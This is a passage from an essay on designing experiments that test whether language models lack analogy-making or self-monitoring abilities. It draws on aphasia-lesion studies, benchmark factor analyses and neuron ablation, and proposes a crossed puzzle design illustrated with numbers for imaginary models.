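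The inference is easier when researchers already know which component is missing. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) uses such a case to study aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. According to a leading theory, people name a picture in two stages, first choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. LLaVA 1.6 can name pictures, but it produces text tokens, so it has nothing that corresponds to the second stage.

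The team added random noise to LLaVA's weights so that it would make errors, and compared it with 88 patients on 175 pictures. They predicted that the patients and the model would tend to make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for a cat, on the same pictures, but not errors of sound, such as "mat" for a cat. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a response was most and least common on exactly the same pictures for the patients and the model.

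| Response | Predicted to match | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct name | Yes | 0.50 |
| Word with a related meaning | Yes | 0.32 |
| Word related in meaning and sound | Yes | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | Yes | 0.44 |
| Nonword that sounds like the right word | No firm prediction | 0.35 |
| No response | No firm prediction | 0.42 |
| Real word that only sounds similar | No | 0.11 |
| Nonword unlike the right word | No | 0.08 |

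The predictions held, but the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The 95% interval is 0.17 to 0.46 for errors of meaning and −0.04 to 0.26 for similar-sounding words, so the two overlap. Nonwords that sound like the right word matched too, although sound defines that category. Some of the model's errors also came from misreading the pictures rather than from language, including its failures on easy words such as "ball" and "rake".

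Yang and colleagues could reason from a known gap to the failures it should cause. With analogy and self-reference, researchers must reason from failures to a possible gap, which is harder because several gaps could cause the same failure. They can still copy the most useful part of the method by writing down beforehand which failures a gap should cause and which it should not. The predictions need to be specific. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that some damaged models broadly resembled certain groups of patients but differed greatly from them in the number of symptoms and in which symptoms occurred together.

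### Attempts to profile abilities

Another approach is to measure many abilities and look for low scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets out a plan for this. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It treats analogy as one kind of reasoning. Metacognition includes self-monitoring, since it covers knowing one's limits, judging how sure to be, and noticing and correcting errors.

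The framework doesn't yet show which faculty current models lack, because its example profiles are of hypothetical systems. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) listed metacognition among the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing and announced a $200,000 competition to fill those gaps. The framework also measures what a system achieves, not how it does so. This is sensible for comparing very different systems, but it means a model could score well on self-knowledge by inference alone, without introspective access.

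Hendrycks and colleagues did score real models. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
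| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's largest gap was in storing new long-term memories. This is fairly clearly a missing component, but it is neither analogy nor self-reference, so it supports the fourth hypothesis for any failure that depends on remembering earlier sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score, since a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory.

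The profile has no separate row for analogy or self-monitoring. The closest it comes to self-monitoring is a test of whether a model avoids making up facts, which counts for 4 of the 10 retrieval points. GPT-5 got none of those 4. The scores are from 2025 and predate the models now in use. Even an up-to-date profile would show where a model does badly but not why, since a low reasoning score might come from weak vision or working memory.

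### One general ability or several

If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, a single number for each model may predict most of its scores. Statisticians call such a number a general factor. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. It accounted for 65.6% of the variance in those scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

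Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar pattern in more recent data, using leaderboard results from July 2026 for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For the four benchmarks that imitate professional work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors.

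Other studies have found different numbers of factors, partly because they use different rules for when to keep an extra one. Zhu notes that one analysis found three factors in 29 models and that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in 60 models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions an analysis whose second factor was "Claudiness", a pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics common in Claude models.

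The general factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the main component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This is weak evidence, because the first group had eight models and the second only four.

A general factor is a pattern in scores and doesn't have to reflect a single mechanism. Suppose each test draws on a different subset of a hundred small skills. Scores on tests that share skills will correlate, even if no general ability exists. Progress over time also makes scores correlate, because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor.

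Finding a single general factor in models' test scores is weak evidence against a missing component. Factor analysis works on differences between models, and an ability that every model lacks produces no differences. If a class sat ten exams and one was in a language that nobody had learned, everyone would fail that exam, but scores on the other nine could still show a strong general factor.

If some models had an ability such as analogy-making or self-monitoring and others didn't, scores on tests that require it should vary together across models more than general ability explains. The absence of that pattern would be evidence that the ability isn't a separate component, but only if several of the tests isolated it. Zhu's benchmarks cover professional work, academic knowledge, coding, retrieval from long texts and following instructions, and none was designed to isolate analogy or self-monitoring.

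### A crossed design

An experiment can test self-reference and analogy-making separately. The model is given a letter puzzle with a proposed answer and must decide whether the answer is right and correct it if it is wrong. Half of the proposed answers are right, so a model can't do well by rejecting every answer.

Suppose the alphabet runs *m t c x r k w b*. In the version that needs analogy, the solver sees *m t c* change to *m t x* and has to work out what *r k w* changes to. The proposed answer, *r k x*, is wrong because *b* follows *w* in this alphabet. The version that doesn't need analogy gives the rule, "replace the last letter with the next one in the list". The solver still has to use the strange alphabet but no longer has to find the relation.

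The test for self-reference presents the same proposed answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as somebody else's work in the user's message, so both versions require the same knowledge of letters. Tsui's test of self-correction made this comparison with planted errors. Answers the model gave on earlier runs would be better, because it may treat its own kind of mistake differently. A further check would leave the text in the place of the model's reply but tell the model that another system wrote it. If the errors remained, the problem would be the text's position, not who wrote it.

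Stating the rule makes a puzzle easier, so the experimenter has to make puzzles that state the rule harder in some other way, such as by using longer strings. The experimenter can use people's scores to match the difficulty of the two versions. If people get 90% right on both, the versions are about equally difficult for a solver that can make analogies. Matching them on the tested model's scores instead would remove the difference the experiment is meant to find.

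Let *N* be the percentage correct when a puzzle needs neither ability, *A* when it needs only analogy, *S* when it needs only self-reference, and *B* when it needs both. Then:

analogy deficit = *N* − *A*

self-reference deficit = *N* − *S*

interaction = (*N* − *B*) − (*N* − *A*) − (*N* − *S*) = *A* + *S* − *N* − *B*

The interaction is the loss when a puzzle needs both abilities, minus the sum of the two separate losses. The table shows invented numbers for four imaginary models.

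| Model | *N* | *A* | *S* | *B* | Analogy deficit | Self-reference deficit | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak | 90 | 88 | 60 | 57 | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| Elm | 90 | 45 | 88 | 44 | 45 | 2 | −1 |
| Ash | 90 | 75 | 70 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Fir | 60 | 58 | 61 | 59 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Oak has trouble with its own work and Elm with analogies, so together they form a double dissociation. Ash has some trouble with both. Fir does badly on all the puzzles, which suggests a common cause, perhaps that it can't locate letters in the alphabet.

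Fir might also be unable to check anyone's work, including its own. The design would miss this because it measures only whether a model has more trouble checking its own text than checking other text. Asking each model to solve the same puzzles from scratch would expose the problem. If Fir solved 90% of them but still checked solutions badly, its weakness would be in checking.

Ash's interaction could easily be chance, although a real one would be plausible, since recognising that two failed attempts were really the same attempt requires both abilities. With 400 puzzles in each condition and independent errors, the 95% margin on the interaction is about 8 points either way. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If a puzzle has two separate steps that must both succeed, their chances multiply instead of adding. Elm's expected score on puzzles that need both abilities is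 then 90% × (45/90) × (88/90), or 44%, which matches its actual score.

To tell a missing ability from an unreliable one, the experimenter should repeat the test with a reminder, such as "check the answer before you go on" or "first work out what changed". If Ash's deficits nearly vanished with the reminder, Ash had the abilities but wasn't using them. The reminder must not give away the rule or say that the answer is wrong, because the model would then not have to find the rule or the error itself. A third run could change the format, for instance by numbering the letters of the alphabet or allowing more room for written reasoning.

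The four hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Analogy deficit | Self-reference deficit | With a reminder | With an easier format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reference is missing | Small | Large | Deficit remains | Deficit remains |
| Analogy is missing | Large | Small | Deficit remains | Deficit remains |
| Both are present but unreliable | Varies with the setting | Varies with the setting | Deficits shrink | May vary |
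| Some other cause | Small | Small | Little change | Errors fall in every condition |

Real results may not fit a single explanation, since a model could lack both abilities, or lack one and also have trouble with tokens. The design also tests only the self-monitoring half of the first hypothesis. Testing the other half, introspective access, would require a method such as concept injection.

### Does the gap cause the blind spots?

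Oak's large deficit would show that it is bad at checking its own work, but not that this causes its illegal moves in sliding puzzles. Three further tests address the cause.

One test is to train the ability and see whether failures on unrelated tasks become less common. An experimenter could teach Oak to catch its own mistakes in arithmetic, then test it on sliding puzzles, noughts and crosses and continuity in stories, all chosen before the training. A second copy of Oak should get the same amount of arithmetic training without any self-correction, since extra practice might help by itself. If only the self-correcting copy improved, and mainly on tasks where errors had gone unnoticed, that would be strong evidence for the first hypothesis. If Oak learned to check its arithmetic but still made illegal moves, the moves probably have another cause, or the checking didn't carry over to puzzles.

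A second test starts with a model that does the tasks well and disables the ability. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, show how this might work. They used 46 tasks and pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the answers:

contribution ≈ (activity on the first problem − activity on the second) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

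For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the largest contributions and replaced their activity with the activity from the other problem. They then measured how much accuracy fell on all the other tasks. Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results. These are the averages for six open models:

| Type of task the neurons came from | Fall on other tasks of that type | Fall on other types of task |
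| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

So large language models have partly separate components for different kinds of thinking, and Han and colleagues found much the same division in all six models. This makes the method's first assumption, that there are components to find, more plausible for models. But the four types of thinking did not include analogy or self-monitoring, and Nordfors's experiment silencing "tipping point" neurons tested only whether a model could name a pattern.

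The crossed design could supply the pairs of problems. Showing a model the same wrong answer, once as its own and once as another's, should reveal neurons that matter specifically for catching its own errors. If the first hypothesis is right, silencing these neurons in a model that solves sliding puzzles should bring back the illegal moves, while silencing the neurons for analogy should not. Silencing either set must also do the same amount of general damage. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which silenced parts of models to compare reading with writing, measured general damage by how far each change shifted the model's next-token predictions. This kind of experiment requires access to the network and can't be run on a model that lacks the ability, because that model has no neurons for it to silence.

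The third test asks whether the deficit predicts failures on new tasks better than general ability does alone. An experimenter would measure many models and fit an equation such as:

failure rate on new tasks = *a* + *b* × general ability + *c* × self-reference deficit

If two models have the same general ability but one has a deficit of 5 points and the other a deficit of 30, the second should fail more often on the kinds of task the hypothesis names. The last term has to improve predictions for models and tasks not used to fit the equation, because adding a term nearly always improves the fit to the data the equation was fitted to. Zhu's method of hiding one benchmark at a time is a good way to test this. Comparing models released at about the same time would avoid mistaking general progress for an effect of the deficit.

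Both deficits are calculated from *N*, so if a model does well on those puzzles by chance, both will look too large and will seem related. *Reading Without a Reader* withdrew one of its own statistics because the two scores it compared shared a term. Calculating the analogy deficit from one half of the *N* puzzles and the self-reference deficit from the other half avoids this problem.

The three tests can disagree. For example, training might shrink a blind spot that the deficit did not predict, if the training also taught the model something else. Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining a damaged network could create, remove or reverse a dissociation, so a result after training does not reliably show what the model was like before it.

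### Conditions for a fair test

Leaked test items are the easiest problem to prevent. The experimenter can generate new alphabets and puzzles for each study and keep them private until the study is over. Burnell and colleagues want an independent party to check the tasks and the results. For older tests, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones. A sharp drop in the score would suggest the model had learned the originals.

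Targeted training is harder to rule out, because a developer can train a model on a type of puzzle without seeing the test. Sotala's point that later success on published puzzles proves little applies here too. The best protection is to test several kinds of task that need the same ability but have little else in common. If a model fails at analogies in letters, stories and grids, the format of any one of them is also much less likely to be the cause.

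The format of a test can greatly affect a model's score. When Haznitrama and colleagues removed the answer options from one set of pattern puzzles, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5%. A ranking based on either version alone would have been misleading. Each test also needs to be run more than once. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

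A human baseline shows whether a failure is unusual. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the models. Haznitrama and colleagues had only nine to eleven participants, too few for a precise standard, but their results show why people and models should do the same version of the task. People solved about 43% of the pattern puzzles when they were presented as text, compared with 81% for pictures in an earlier study. The models generally did better with text. For the crossed design, people should also check their own earlier answers mixed with those of others. If they overlook their own mistakes as often as Oak does, Oak's deficit is real, but people have it too.

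Experimenters can choose which harness to use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They acknowledge that this is a bit like deciding that someone has become more intelligent because they have a calculator. To find out what a model itself lacks, the experimenter should also run it in a minimal harness, with the same memory and reasoning allowance in all four conditions.

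Testing for self-reference needs particular care because a harness can remove the deficit without changing the model. If the harness sends every answer to a fresh copy of Oak for review, the copy processes it as somebody else's work. Oak's score on its own answers would then rise from 60% to about 90%, although the model would be no better at detecting its own mistakes.
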